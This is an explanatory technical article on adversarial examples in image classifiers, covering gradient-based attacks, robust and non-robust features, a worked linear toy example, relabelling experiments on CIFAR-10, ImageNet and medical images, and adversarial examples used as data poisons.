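# Do adversarial examples contain meaningful class features, and which label should they carry in training?

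## Adversarial examples, their two labels, and what "semantic" can mean

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The best-known cases are photographs. For example, an attacker takes a photograph that a model correctly classifies as a dog and changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the model then classifies it as a cat. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found such a change for every image they tried, and they altered a set of unrelated photographs so that AlexNet, a prominent network of the time, classified them as ostriches.

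The altered photograph has two possible labels. Its natural label is "dog", because a person still sees a dog, and its adversarial label is "cat", the class the model now predicts. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the adversarial label is often more than a mistake, because the perturbation (the small difference between the two photographs) can contain real information about cats, enough for another model to learn from. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what counts as information about cats and on how the label is then used.

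### How an attack works

An image classifier takes an image as a list of pixel values, $x$, and outputs a score for each class on a fixed list. CIFAR-10, the dataset used in much of this research, has images of 32 by 32 pixels and ten classes, including dog and cat. Training adjusts the network's parameters, $\theta$, to reduce a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which is smaller when the network gives the label $y$ a higher probability. The training program computes a gradient (how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly) and uses it to adjust all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

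An attacker can use the same method but hold the parameters fixed and change the pixels. The change has to be limited, since otherwise the attacker could replace the image with a photograph of a cat. The usual limit is a perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, which caps the size of the perturbation $\delta$ under a stated norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line distance, so the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over all of them. For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues allowed an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.5 with pixel values between 0 and 1. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 values in an image, changes each value by about two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

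Attacks also differ in their goal. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls an attack targeted if the attacker chooses which wrong class the model should predict, and untargeted if any wrong class will do. The standard method for both is projected gradient descent (PGD). A targeted attack that makes the model classify the dog as a "cat" works as follows.

1. Start from the dog photograph, or from a random point within the budget around it.
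2. Compute the gradient of the loss for the label "cat" with respect to the pixels.
3. Move the pixels a small fixed step in the direction that lowers this loss, which makes "cat" more probable.
4. If the new image lies outside the budget, replace it with the nearest image inside. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The untargeted version starts from the label "dog" and climbs instead of descending. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of it, for an $\ell_\infty$ budget, as

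$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $\Pi$ is the projection. The sign function makes every pixel value move up or down by the same amount. The targeted attack replaces $y$ with "cat" and the plus sign with a minus sign. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), needs less computation because it takes a single step of the full size $\varepsilon$.

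### Accuracy and the two training objectives

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation budget, so a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is. One CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% against twenty steps. Testing with only the one-step attack would have overstated its robustness by about ten percentage points.

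NIST describes many defences that looked good under weak attacks until somebody tried stronger ones. The common remedy is now AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for robustness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four attacks in AutoAttack: two self-tuning versions of PGD, an attack that looks for a nearby decision boundary, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients.

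Standard training looks for parameters that make the average loss small on examples from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[L(\theta, x, y)\right]$$

Adversarial training puts an attacker inside the average:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximization finds the perturbation in the allowed set $\Delta$ that raises the loss most for the current parameters, and the outer minimization finds parameters that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. In practice, the training program runs PGD against the current network, updates the parameters on the perturbed images, and then attacks the updated network. The label $y$ is "dog" throughout, and "cat" is only one of the wrong answers the attack may produce. The procedure takes much longer than standard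 training. It also usually lowers accuracy on clean images somewhat, as Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) stress in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*.

### The older view: accidents of statistics or geometry

Before 2019, most explanations treated the wrong label as an accident. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples occupy low-probability "pockets" that random sampling almost never hits, even though nearly every image has one close by, much as every real number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. Such a classifier is possible, but Tanay and Griffin (2016) point out in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the analogy does not explain why training would produce one.

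Goodfellow and colleagues offered a simpler mechanism. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$. An attacker who shifts every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by $\varepsilon m n$. No pixel moves by more than $\varepsilon$, but the total change grows with the number of pixels, and images have many pixels. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption of linearity on real networks and found that an image and its adversarial version lie in different linear regions, with more bends along the attack direction than along a random one. Shamir and colleagues (2019) gave a purely geometric account in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*. They showed that adversarial examples that change only a few input values follow from the fact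 that a network divides a high-dimensional space into a limited number of labelled regions.

None of these accounts requires the perturbation to have anything to do with cats. But an adversarial example made for one model often fools another, and this early finding, called transfer, was hard to reconcile with the idea of pure accident. Szegedy and colleagues perturbed handwritten digits to fool one small network, then gave them to a second network of a different size, which misclassified 20.3% of them. The second network made no errors on digits with random noise of greater magnitude. If the weak points were specific to each network, it is hard to see why two networks would share them.

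### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues explain the sharing by way of the data: different models learn the same fragile signals because those signals really do predict the class. To make this precise they define a feature as any function $f$ from an image to a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. They work with two classes, so let $y = +1$ stand for cat and $y = -1$ for dog. A feature is *useful* if, for some $\rho > 0$,

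$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[y\cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho$$

In other words, $f$ tends to be positive for cats and negative for dogs on natural images. It doesn't have to be right every time, or measure something a person could describe.

A feature is *robustly useful* if, for some $\gamma > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ y\cdot f(x+\delta)\,\Big] \ge \gamma$$

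The infimum represents an attacker who picks, for each image, the allowed perturbation that most damages this feature. If $f$ still points to the right class on average, it is robust. A *useful, non-robust* feature has usefulness clearly above zero but fails the robust condition for every $\gamma \ge 0$, so the attacker can reverse its correlation with the class.

In the toy distribution from Tsipras and colleagues, one coordinate of the input equals the label 95% of the time. Each of 10,000 others is random noise with variance one, centred on 0.03 times the label. The single coordinate has a usefulness of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and each of the others has 0.03. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.06, the single coordinate's usefulness drops to 0.84 in the worst case, so it stays robust, while that of each other coordinate drops to −0.03, so it points to the wrong class. However, the average of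 these fragile coordinates classifies unperturbed inputs with over 99% accuracy, better than the robust coordinate, so standard training tends to use them.

These formulas do not involve a human observer. Whether a feature is robust depends on the budget, and a larger $\varepsilon$ can turn a robust feature into a non-robust one. We need a further assumption to say that robust features are the ones people use. This is plausible for small budgets, since people still see the dog in the perturbed image. The definition is also loose enough that a useful robust feature mixed with a useless fragile one could formally count as a useful non-robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues concede this, though they argue that their experiments rule this case out.

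### Three claims inside "semantic"

People who ask whether adversarial perturbations are "semantic" may have any of three claims in mind.

The weakest claim is that the perturbation has *predictive content*, meaning that whatever the attack added to the dog photograph also helps to tell cats from other animals in natural photographs. The direct test is to attack many images, label each with its adversarial class, train a new model only on these images, and test it on unmodified photographs with their true labels. The whole training set looks mislabelled to a person. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the same test to medical images, where the labels would look wrong to a radiologist. Ilyas and colleagues found accuracy above chance, which is evidence for predictive content provided that nothing else in the images reveals the label. Transfer between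 models is weaker evidence, because two models might share a mistake as easily as a useful signal.

A claim of *visible content* means that someone who looks at the perturbation, perhaps magnified, can recognise a cat in it. Testing this claim requires human observers, ideally ones who do not know the target class, because a model's accuracy cannot settle it. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a simple linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. The most damaging perturbation for such a model is the sign of its weights, and it raised the error rate to 99%. Those weights plainly encode something about 3s and 7s, yet the researchers judged that a human observer would not readily connect the resulting pattern with either digit.

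In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) propose that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of the patterns people use, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A slight change to such a piece could change the model's output and still look like noise. The features might instead respond to artefacts of the dataset that have nothing to do with the animal. Either kind of feature would help predict the class, so the relabelling test cannot distinguish between them.

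In their own test, they first train a network on relabelled adversarial examples, so that it should rely on non-robust features. They then make each test image by adjusting a randomly chosen picture until an adversarially trained network represents it internally in almost the same way as, for example, a dog photograph. Only the features used by this robust network should then indicate "dog". If non-robust features were separate artefacts, the network trained on relabelled examples should do no better than chance on these images, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. It scored between 21% and 23%. In a stricter version, in which the robust features in the training set pointed to the wrong class, the score was only 11% to 14%. These results support some overlap between the two kinds of feature, but they don't show which image regions matter, and that evidence would be needed before concluding that the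 features are literally animal parts such as noses or whiskers.

### Three decisions about labels

The question of which label the example should carry also combines three separate decisions. Someone who trains on adversarial examples has to choose which label guides the attack, which label to attach to the result, and whether to compute the perturbations once or keep recomputing them.

For an image of a dog, an attack guided by the label "dog" pushes the image away from that class and towards whichever wrong class is easiest to reach. An attack guided by "cat" pulls the image towards cat, and seems more likely to put cat-related information into the pixels. Neither choice fixes the training label, since an image pulled towards "cat" can still be labelled "dog". A fixed set contains perturbations made against one finished model, so training a new model on it never exposes that model to attacks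 on its own weaknesses. For that reason, Goodfellow and colleagues continually recomputed their adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues took an intermediate approach, keeping a pool of adversarial examples and replacing a random part of it as training went on.

Ordinary adversarial training perturbs a dog image away from "dog", labels it "dog" (NIST uses the phrase "correct labels"), and recomputes the perturbation at every step. The relabelling experiment perturbs the image towards "cat", labels it "cat", and computes the perturbation once. Because the procedures differ in all three choices, a difference between the resulting models is not enough to show that the label caused it. Switching the label to "cat" while leaving the rest of adversarial training unchanged would not work either. If the attack moves the image towards "cat" and the training label is also "cat", the attack and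 the training both lower the same loss, so the model is no longer trained to resist the attack.

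## A worked example: the same data under different labels

The effect of the label is easiest to see in a problem small enough to solve by hand. The example below is invented, with numbers chosen to make the pattern clear. It adapts the toy distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature and many weak ones, and shows the results of training the same simple learner in five ways.

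### The data, the attacker and the learner

Let the natural label $y$ be $+1$ for cat and $-1$ for dog, equally often. Each feature is the label times a mean, plus independent Gaussian noise with variance one:

$$x_i = y\,\mu_i + z_i, \qquad z_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

One strong feature has mean 1, and 1,000 weak features have mean 0.05. The sign of the strong feature gives the right class 84% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature is right only 52% of the time, but the sign of the sum of all 1,000 is right 94% of the time.

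The attacker may shift every feature by up to $\varepsilon = 0.1$. That can lower the strong feature's mean from 1 to 0.9, which hardly matters, but it can reverse the sign of a weak feature's mean, from 0.05 to −0.05. So the strong feature is robust and the weak ones are useful but non-robust.

The learner predicts the sign of a weighted sum, $w\cdot x$. It sets each weight to the feature's average correlation with the training label $t$ (here just the average product of the two):

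$$w_i = \mathbb{E}[t\,x_i]$$

This is the result of minimizing the loss $-t\,(w\cdot x)$ plus a penalty of $\tfrac12\|w\|_2^2$ that keeps the weights finite. Ilyas and colleagues use the same linear loss, without the penalty, as their simplest case of standard training. The example assumes unlimited data, so the averages are exact.

To get the accuracies, multiply the model's output by the true label. The product $y\,(w\cdot x)$ is normally distributed with mean $w\cdot\mu$ and standard deviation $\|w\|_2$, and the prediction is right when the product is positive. An attacker who knows the weights moves each feature by 0.1 against the sign of its weight, which lowers the product by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Therefore

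$$\text{clean} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\|w\|_2}\right), \qquad \text{robust} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu - \varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2}\right)$$

where $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $a$. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, derive the robust formula in a more general form that covers other norms.

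### Five ways of training

**Standard training.** The training label is $y$, so the weights equal the means: 1 for the strong feature and 0.05 for each weak one. Then $w\cdot\mu = 1 + 1000\times0.05^2 = 3.5$ and $\|w\|_2 = \sqrt{3.5} \approx 1.87$, which gives a clean accuracy of 97%. No classifier can do better on this data, according to the minimum-error formula in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026). But the weights sum to 51, so the attacker can subtract 5.1 from an average of 3.5, and robust accuracy is 20%.

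The next three training sets all come from attacking this standard model. Its weights are all positive, so an attack towards class $t$ adds $0.1\,t$ to every feature. (All the perturbed inputs stay in the training set, including those that the attack fails to push into the target class.)

**Random target, adversarial label.** The attacker picks $t$ by tossing a coin for each input and labels the result $t$. The original features are uncorrelated with $t$, so anything the learner finds must come from the perturbation. The learner gives every feature a weight of 0.1. The new model's clean accuracy is 95%, only two points below the standard model's, although none of its training labels depended on the true class. It has learned the direction of each feature's correlation with the class but not the strength, since the strong feature gets the same weight as a weak one. The attack also shifts the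 strong feature, but this contributes very little to the result, since accuracy without that feature would still be 94%. Robust accuracy is 6%.

**Opposite class, adversarial label.** The attacker now always pushes the input towards the wrong class and labels it as that class, so $t = -y$. The strong feature still points to the original class, so its weight is $-1 + 0.1 = -0.9$. Each weak feature gets $-0.05 + 0.1 = +0.05$, the same weight as under standard training. On natural inputs, the weak features together contribute $1000 \times 0.05^2 = 2.5$ in the right direction and the strong feature contributes 0.9 in the wrong direction. Clean accuracy is 81%. About 82% of the labels in this training set would look wrong to someone who judged the class by the sign of the strong feature.

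**Opposite class, natural label.** The inputs are the same, but the labels are the ones a person would give. The weights become 0.9 and −0.05. Although the labels are correct, the weak features point the wrong way in the training data, so the model learns to associate them with the wrong class. Its clean accuracy is 19%, far worse than guessing, and its robust accuracy is about 0.01%.

**The optimum of adversarial training.** The learner minimizes its loss on naturally labeled examples under the worst perturbation for its own weights. The solution, derived below, keeps a weight of 0.9 on the strong feature and drops all the weak ones. Clean accuracy falls to 84%, but robust accuracy is 82%.

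| Training | Strong weight | Each weak weight | $w\cdot\mu$ | $\lVert w\rVert_2$ | $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$ | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 0.05 | 3.5 | 1.87 | 5.1 | 97% | 20% |
| Random target, adversarial label | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.1 | 3.16 | 10.01 | 95% | 6% |
| Opposite class, adversarial label | −0.9 | 0.05 | 1.6 | 1.82 | 5.09 | 81% | 3% |
| Opposite class, natural label | 0.9 | −0.05 | −1.6 | 1.82 | 5.09 | 19% | ≈0% |
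| Optimum of adversarial training | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 84% | 82% |

Ilyas and colleagues used both kinds of target on images, and random targets again led to higher clean accuracy than targets determined by the original class.

### Two classes and ten

The 81% and 19% accuracies must add up to 100% because there are only two classes. If $t = -y$ for every training example, switching from one set of labels to the other reverses the sign of every weight and therefore every prediction, so exactly one of the two models is right on each test input. The robust accuracies don't add up to 100% because the attacker perturbs the test inputs separately against each model. About 97% of test inputs lie so close to the shared decision boundary that the attacker can make either model misclassify them.

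The symmetry breaks with ten classes. Suppose the attacker always pushes dogs towards "cat", cats towards "deer", and so on, with the last class pushed towards "dog". Changing from natural to adversarial labels then only renames the classes. A learner that treats all class names alike will produce the same model with its outputs renamed, so the adversarial-label model predicts "cat" exactly where the natural-label model predicts "dog". The adversarial-label model is therefore right about a natural photograph of a cat only when the natural-label model mistakes it for a dog. This is one of nine possible mistakes, whereas a two-class problem has only one.

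If the natural-label model had a clean accuracy of 19%, its errors could all be of the required kind, and the adversarial-label model would reach 81%. If the errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the adversarial-label model would reach only 9%. So on a dataset like CIFAR-10, high accuracy under adversarial labels limits the accuracy that natural labels can give on the same inputs but doesn't determine it, and finding it requires training both models. If the attacker picks the targets at random, even the renaming fails, because the natural label no longer determines the adversarial one.

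### Why recomputing the perturbation changes the outcome

Training on perturbed inputs with natural labels gave 19% clean accuracy in one row of the table and 84% in another. The first model scored lower because it was trained only on perturbations made against the standard model. Those perturbations shifted each weak feature from 0.05 to −0.05, and the model learned the reversed signal as if it were a real property of cats.

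An attacker facing this new model would push the weak features the other way, because their weights are now negative. This would raise their mean to 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15. Retraining the model from scratch on those inputs gives each weak feature a weight of 0.15, a clean accuracy of 96% and a robust accuracy of 8%. The next round of attack and retraining returns the weights to 0.9 and −0.05. Training keeps alternating between these two models and never reaches the robust one.

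Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this reversal in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*. They assume that the features are independent given the label, and that the model is linear and trained with the soft-margin SVM loss. If the model retrains fully on each new attack, the weight on any feature whose mean is within the budget cannot keep its sign from one round to the next.

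The way out is to change the weights only a little before attacking again. While a weak weight is positive, the attack makes that feature's mean −0.05, so training lowers the weight. Once the weight is negative, the attack makes the mean 0.15, and training raises it. Either way the weight moves back towards zero. The strong feature's mean under attack is 0.9, so its weight keeps a steady pull upwards. In the limit of small steps, the learner minimizes

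$$-\,w\cdot\mu + \varepsilon\|w\|_1 + \tfrac12\|w\|_2^2$$

and the minimum has a simple form: subtract $\varepsilon$ from each positive mean, and set the weight to zero if the result is negative. That gives 0.9 and 0. Dobriban and colleagues prove that these weights are also the best that any linear classifier can have against this attacker. Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, state the result for classifiers of any shape, so 82% is the highest robust accuracy possible on this data. With several strong features the picture is much the same. In a similar toy problem in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (2022), the best robust classifier spreads its weight evenly over the features stronger than the budget and ignores the rest.

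Balcan and colleagues tested the role of step size on real images, using a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They compared the alternating procedure with direct minimization of the worst-case loss. After ten rounds with five gradient steps per round, robust accuracy was around 20% for the alternating procedure and around 80% for direct minimization. With only one gradient step per round the two were similar, and each extra step made the alternating procedure worse. This fits the explanation above and suggests that how far the model moves between attacks matters, as well as whether the attacks are recomputed.

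A fixed training set can also work. If an attacker shifted the weak features by 0.05 instead of 0.1, their mean under natural labels would be zero and they would carry no signal. A learner trained once on that set would learn the robust weights. Balcan and colleagues show that this smaller perturbation and the robust classifier form an equilibrium, in which neither attacker nor learner can gain by changing strategy alone. A full-strength attack on the standard model shifts the features past this equilibrium.

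### What the example assumes

The calculation shows that this pattern of results is possible, but it depends heavily on several assumptions and can't establish that neural networks produce the pattern for the same reasons.

The model is linear, so the perturbation towards "cat" is the same for every input and copies the signs of the model's weights. In a neural network, the gradient, and therefore the perturbation, changes from image to image, and theorems about networks need different proofs. The same pattern holds for linear models trained on real data. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to separate handwritten 5s from 7s. The standard classifier put weight even on pixels barely correlated with the digit, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation.

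The results also depend on the budget. A budget of 0.1 is twice the weak features' mean and can reverse them, but a budget of 0.03 could not. At 0.03, the adversarial-label model trained on opposite-class targets would be right on only 4% of clean inputs instead of 81%. Robustness would reduce clean accuracy very little, because the best robust classifier could keep the weak features at reduced weight and still reach 96%. The number of weak features matters too. With fewer than 360 of them at the original budget, the strong feature would outweigh them and the same adversarial-label model would do worse than chance.

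The thousand weak features predict the label well together because their noise is independent. If the noise in each pair had a correlation of just 0.01, their combined accuracy would drop from 94% to 68%, and the 81% in the table would become 62%.

Small weights are harder to learn when data is limited. With 400 training examples, the typical random error in a weight is 0.05, as large as the weak weights. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) studies the same averaging learner on a Gaussian problem where a single example is enough for good clean accuracy, and finds that good robust accuracy requires many more.

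Replacing the averaging rule with ordinary least-squares regression doesn't change the predictions for standard training or for either opposite-class set, but training on the random-target set then gives a clean accuracy of about 75%, not the 95% in the table. The original class in that set varies from input to input and is unrelated to the training label, so least squares gives less weight to the combination of features that separates cats from dogs, which it needs to classify natural inputs. With least squares, random targets would therefore do worse than opposite-class targets, whereas Ilyas and colleagues found the reverse on images.

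## Training on a fixed set of adversarial examples under each label

In the worked example, a linear learner recovered the true classes from labels that would look wrong to a person. Ilyas and colleagues ran the same kind of test on neural networks, using photographs from CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. Restricted ImageNet merges 203 of the thousand classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect.

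### How to build a relabelled set

The experiment needs two networks. The attacker perturbs images against one network, and the other learns from the results.

1. Train a network on the original images in the standard way. Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a common design with 50 layers.
2. Pick a target class for each training image. In the *random* version, every class is equally likely, including the true one. Under the *fixed rule*, the target is the next class in the dataset's list. On CIFAR-10 this sends every bird towards "cat", every cat towards "deer" and every dog towards "frog".
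3. Run 100 steps of targeted PGD against the trained network to make it predict the target. The $\ell_2$ budget was 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Restricted ImageNet. Because the ImageNet photographs are much larger, the average change to a pixel value was about the same.
4. Save the perturbed image with the target class as its label, and discard the natural label.
5. Train a new network on the saved pairs, again in the standard way.
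6. Test the new network on unmodified test images with their true labels.

Because the random targets include the true class, about one CIFAR-10 image in ten keeps its correct label. Including the true class makes the label independent of the original class, so a photograph of a dog is as likely to be labeled "dog" as "truck". If the attacker always avoided the true class, the new network could learn that photographs of dogs are never labeled "dog".

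The new networks scored as follows on unmodified test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target as label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed-rule target as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on Restricted ImageNet. But dogs account for 118 of Restricted ImageNet's 203 original classes, so a model that always answered "dog" would score about 58% on a test set with those proportions. Neither relabelled training set encourages that answer. With random targets, only about one training image in nine is labelled "dog", and under the fixed rule every dog photograph has some other label.

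Ilyas and colleagues reported accuracies at the end of training, rather than stopping when accuracy on a held-out validation set peaked, as researchers often do. Their validation images would also have come from the relabelled set, so high accuracy on them would not have implied high accuracy on natural images. They also tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test images that another group had collected to resemble CIFAR-10. The random-target network scored 55% and the fixed-rule network 44%, so the results don't depend on training choices that happened to suit the CIFAR-10 test set.

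### Why the fixed rule is the harder test

When the target labels are random, the visible content of an image doesn't help predict its label. A network trained on such images may learn from the perturbation or learn nothing, but the visible content doesn't mislead it.

Under the fixed rule, the visible object misleads the network. Every photograph of a dog has the label "frog", so a network could fit the whole training set by matching each visible object to its assigned wrong label. It would then get every unmodified test photograph wrong. A network that instead learned from the perturbations would fit the same training set and do well on the test. The first solution uses the robust features, which are normally very useful to networks. An accuracy of 43.7% means that the network relied heavily on the perturbations, even though the robust features looked easier to learn.

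Ilyas and colleagues compared the two solutions by scoring the same network against shifted labels, so that "frog" counted as the right answer for a dog. The network scored 16.2% on this test. It named the true class of a natural photograph more than twice as often as the class that the visible rule would give. The remaining 40% of its answers followed neither rule.

They also repeated the procedure, this time attacking an adversarially trained network. Small perturbations seldom change such a network's prediction, so the attack should put little fragile information into the images. With random targets, accuracy on natural images dropped from 63.3% to 25.2%. With the fixed rule, it dropped from 43.7% to 5.8%, while accuracy against the shifted labels rose from 16.2% to 65.5%. Without a strong signal in the perturbations, the new network learned the rule linking the visible class to the shifted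 label. This is good evidence that the earlier accuracies came from the perturbations and that relabelling alone does not produce them. But 25.2% is still well above chance, so even these perturbations held some information about the target, possibly in robust features.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both CIFAR-10 experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They obtained 62.0% with random targets, very close to the original figure, and 33.4% with the fixed rule, about ten points below the original. Both results are far above chance. The fixed-rule result is unsurprisingly the less stable of the two, because two signals compete in that training set and a small change in the training recipe could favour one over the other. Data augmentation might explain the drop, though neither group tested this. Ilyas and colleagues searched over training settings for each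 dataset and chose no augmentation for the fixed-rule set, whereas the usual recipe of Crawford and colleagues includes random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes, which might blur a fragile signal more than a visible one.

### Networks that learn more from the set are easier to fool

If shared fragile features explain transfer, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, then the ResNet-50's adversarial examples should often fool a network that learns a lot from the relabelled images.

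To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule set made with the ResNet-50 and measured their accuracy on natural test images. They also trained the same architectures on ordinary data and counted how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled them. The architectures that were more accurate after training on the fixed-rule set were also fooled more often. The pattern held under a stricter count, in which the second network had to predict the attacker's target class, not just any wrong class. This count matters because a perturbation could cause an error in a second network without pushing its prediction towards the target class.

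Five architectures and one attacked network are a small sample, and the correlation could have other causes. An architecture that works internally like the ResNet-50 might do well on both measures whether or not the shared features belong to the data. Crawford and colleagues tested the link using perturbations designed to fool the attacked network but not other networks trained in the same way. New networks trained on those images scored 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with the fixed rule, which is about chance. The result of the experiment therefore depends on which adversarial examples are in the training set, and new networks learn from the ones that transfer.

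### The random-target test on medical images

Backgrounds, lighting and camera processing could all supply fragile signals in photographs of animals and vehicles, and images from other sources may not contain similar signals. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* tests this by running the random-target experiment on five datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images for classification. The datasets cover tissue slides (PathMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), retinal scans (OctMNIST), CT slices of organs (OrganSMNIST) and breast ultrasound (BreastMNIST).

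The design follows Ilyas and colleagues, with a few changes. The researchers attacked only training images that the original network classified correctly, using 100 steps of PGD and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. All images were 32 by 32 pixels, and both networks were WRN-16-8, a wide and fairly shallow convolutional design. The researchers avoided pretrained weights because a pretrained network might bring in features it had learned from other images. For each dataset, they tried 32 combinations of training settings for the new network. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, so that a common diagnosis would not dominate the score.

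The new networks did much better than chance on all five datasets. On the tissue slides, balanced accuracy was 59.2%, compared with 11% for guessing and 88.6% for a network trained on the original data. On the chest X-rays, it was 81.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. With a budget of 8/255, the results improved slightly on some datasets and fell further on others, but all stayed well above chance.

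The study also compared these networks with adversarially trained ones, which should rely mainly on robust features. The adversarially trained networks scored 76.1% on the tissue slides and 83.7% on the chest X-rays, so on the X-rays the fragile features alone were almost as useful as the robust ones. Across the five datasets, switching from standard to adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary test images by 2 to 12 percentage points, so the fragile features seem to add something that the robust ones don't.

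The perturbations' usefulness was fairly narrow. The researchers tested all the networks on MedMNIST-C, a version of the test images with blur, noise, altered contrast, JPEG compression and other corruptions. The networks trained on relabelled images scored only slightly above chance, except on the chest X-rays, where they did well. The accuracy of standard networks also dropped sharply. On the tissue slides, the standard network's balanced accuracy fell to 24.9%, while the adversarially trained network kept 45.8%. On the retinal scans, the figures were 27.7% and 60.9%. The perturbations do help predict the class of images from the same source, prepared in the same way, but much of the information they carry seems to be in fine detail that ordinary blurring or compression can destroy. Such corruptions could destroy either a faint sign of disease or a scanner artefact, so these results don't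 show which of them the networks used.

The researchers acknowledge the study's limits. The images are small and two-dimensional, the networks are all convolutional, and the corruptions are artificial. The study also used only random targets, which leaves out the harder case where the visible features consistently point to the wrong label.

### The same images under natural labels

Under the fixed rule, the figures from Ilyas and colleagues imply that natural labels, the ones a person would call correct, would train a worse classifier than adversarial labels. By the renaming argument for ten classes above, training on the same images with natural labels should give a clean accuracy equal to the score against shifted labels, about 16%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial labels.

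Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, made this comparison directly and found a much larger difference. They were studying data poisoning, which means altering training data so that models trained on it work badly. A social media company, for example, might want to publish its users' photographs in a form that people can view as normal but outsiders can't use to train a classifier. Researchers had designed special perturbations for this purpose, but Fowl and colleagues tried ordinary adversarial examples.

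They trained a ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of the ResNet-50) on clean CIFAR-10 images and then perturbed the whole training set against it, using 250 steps of PGD and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 or 4/255. In the untargeted version, the attack raised the loss for the natural label. In the class-targeted version, it pushed each image towards the class three places further down CIFAR-10's list, so airplanes went towards "cat" and cats towards "frog". They then trained new networks from scratch on these perturbed images, which stayed fixed throughout. The results below are for new networks that were also ResNet-18s.

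| CIFAR-10 training images | Training label | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | Natural | 94.6% |
| Random noise, 8/255 | Natural | 90.5% |
| Untargeted attack, 4/255 | Natural | 40.1% |
| Class-targeted attack, 4/255 | Natural | 23.8% |
| Untargeted attack, 8/255 | Natural | 6.3% |
| Class-targeted attack, 8/255 | Natural | 7.3% |
| Untargeted attack, 8/255 | Adversarial | 79.0% |

The last row uses the same kind of perturbed images as the row for the untargeted attack at 8/255 with natural labels. Changing only the labels, from natural to adversarial, raised clean accuracy from below chance to 79%. Four other architectures gave similar results, with clean accuracy of 6% to 11% under natural labels and 74% to 79% under adversarial labels.

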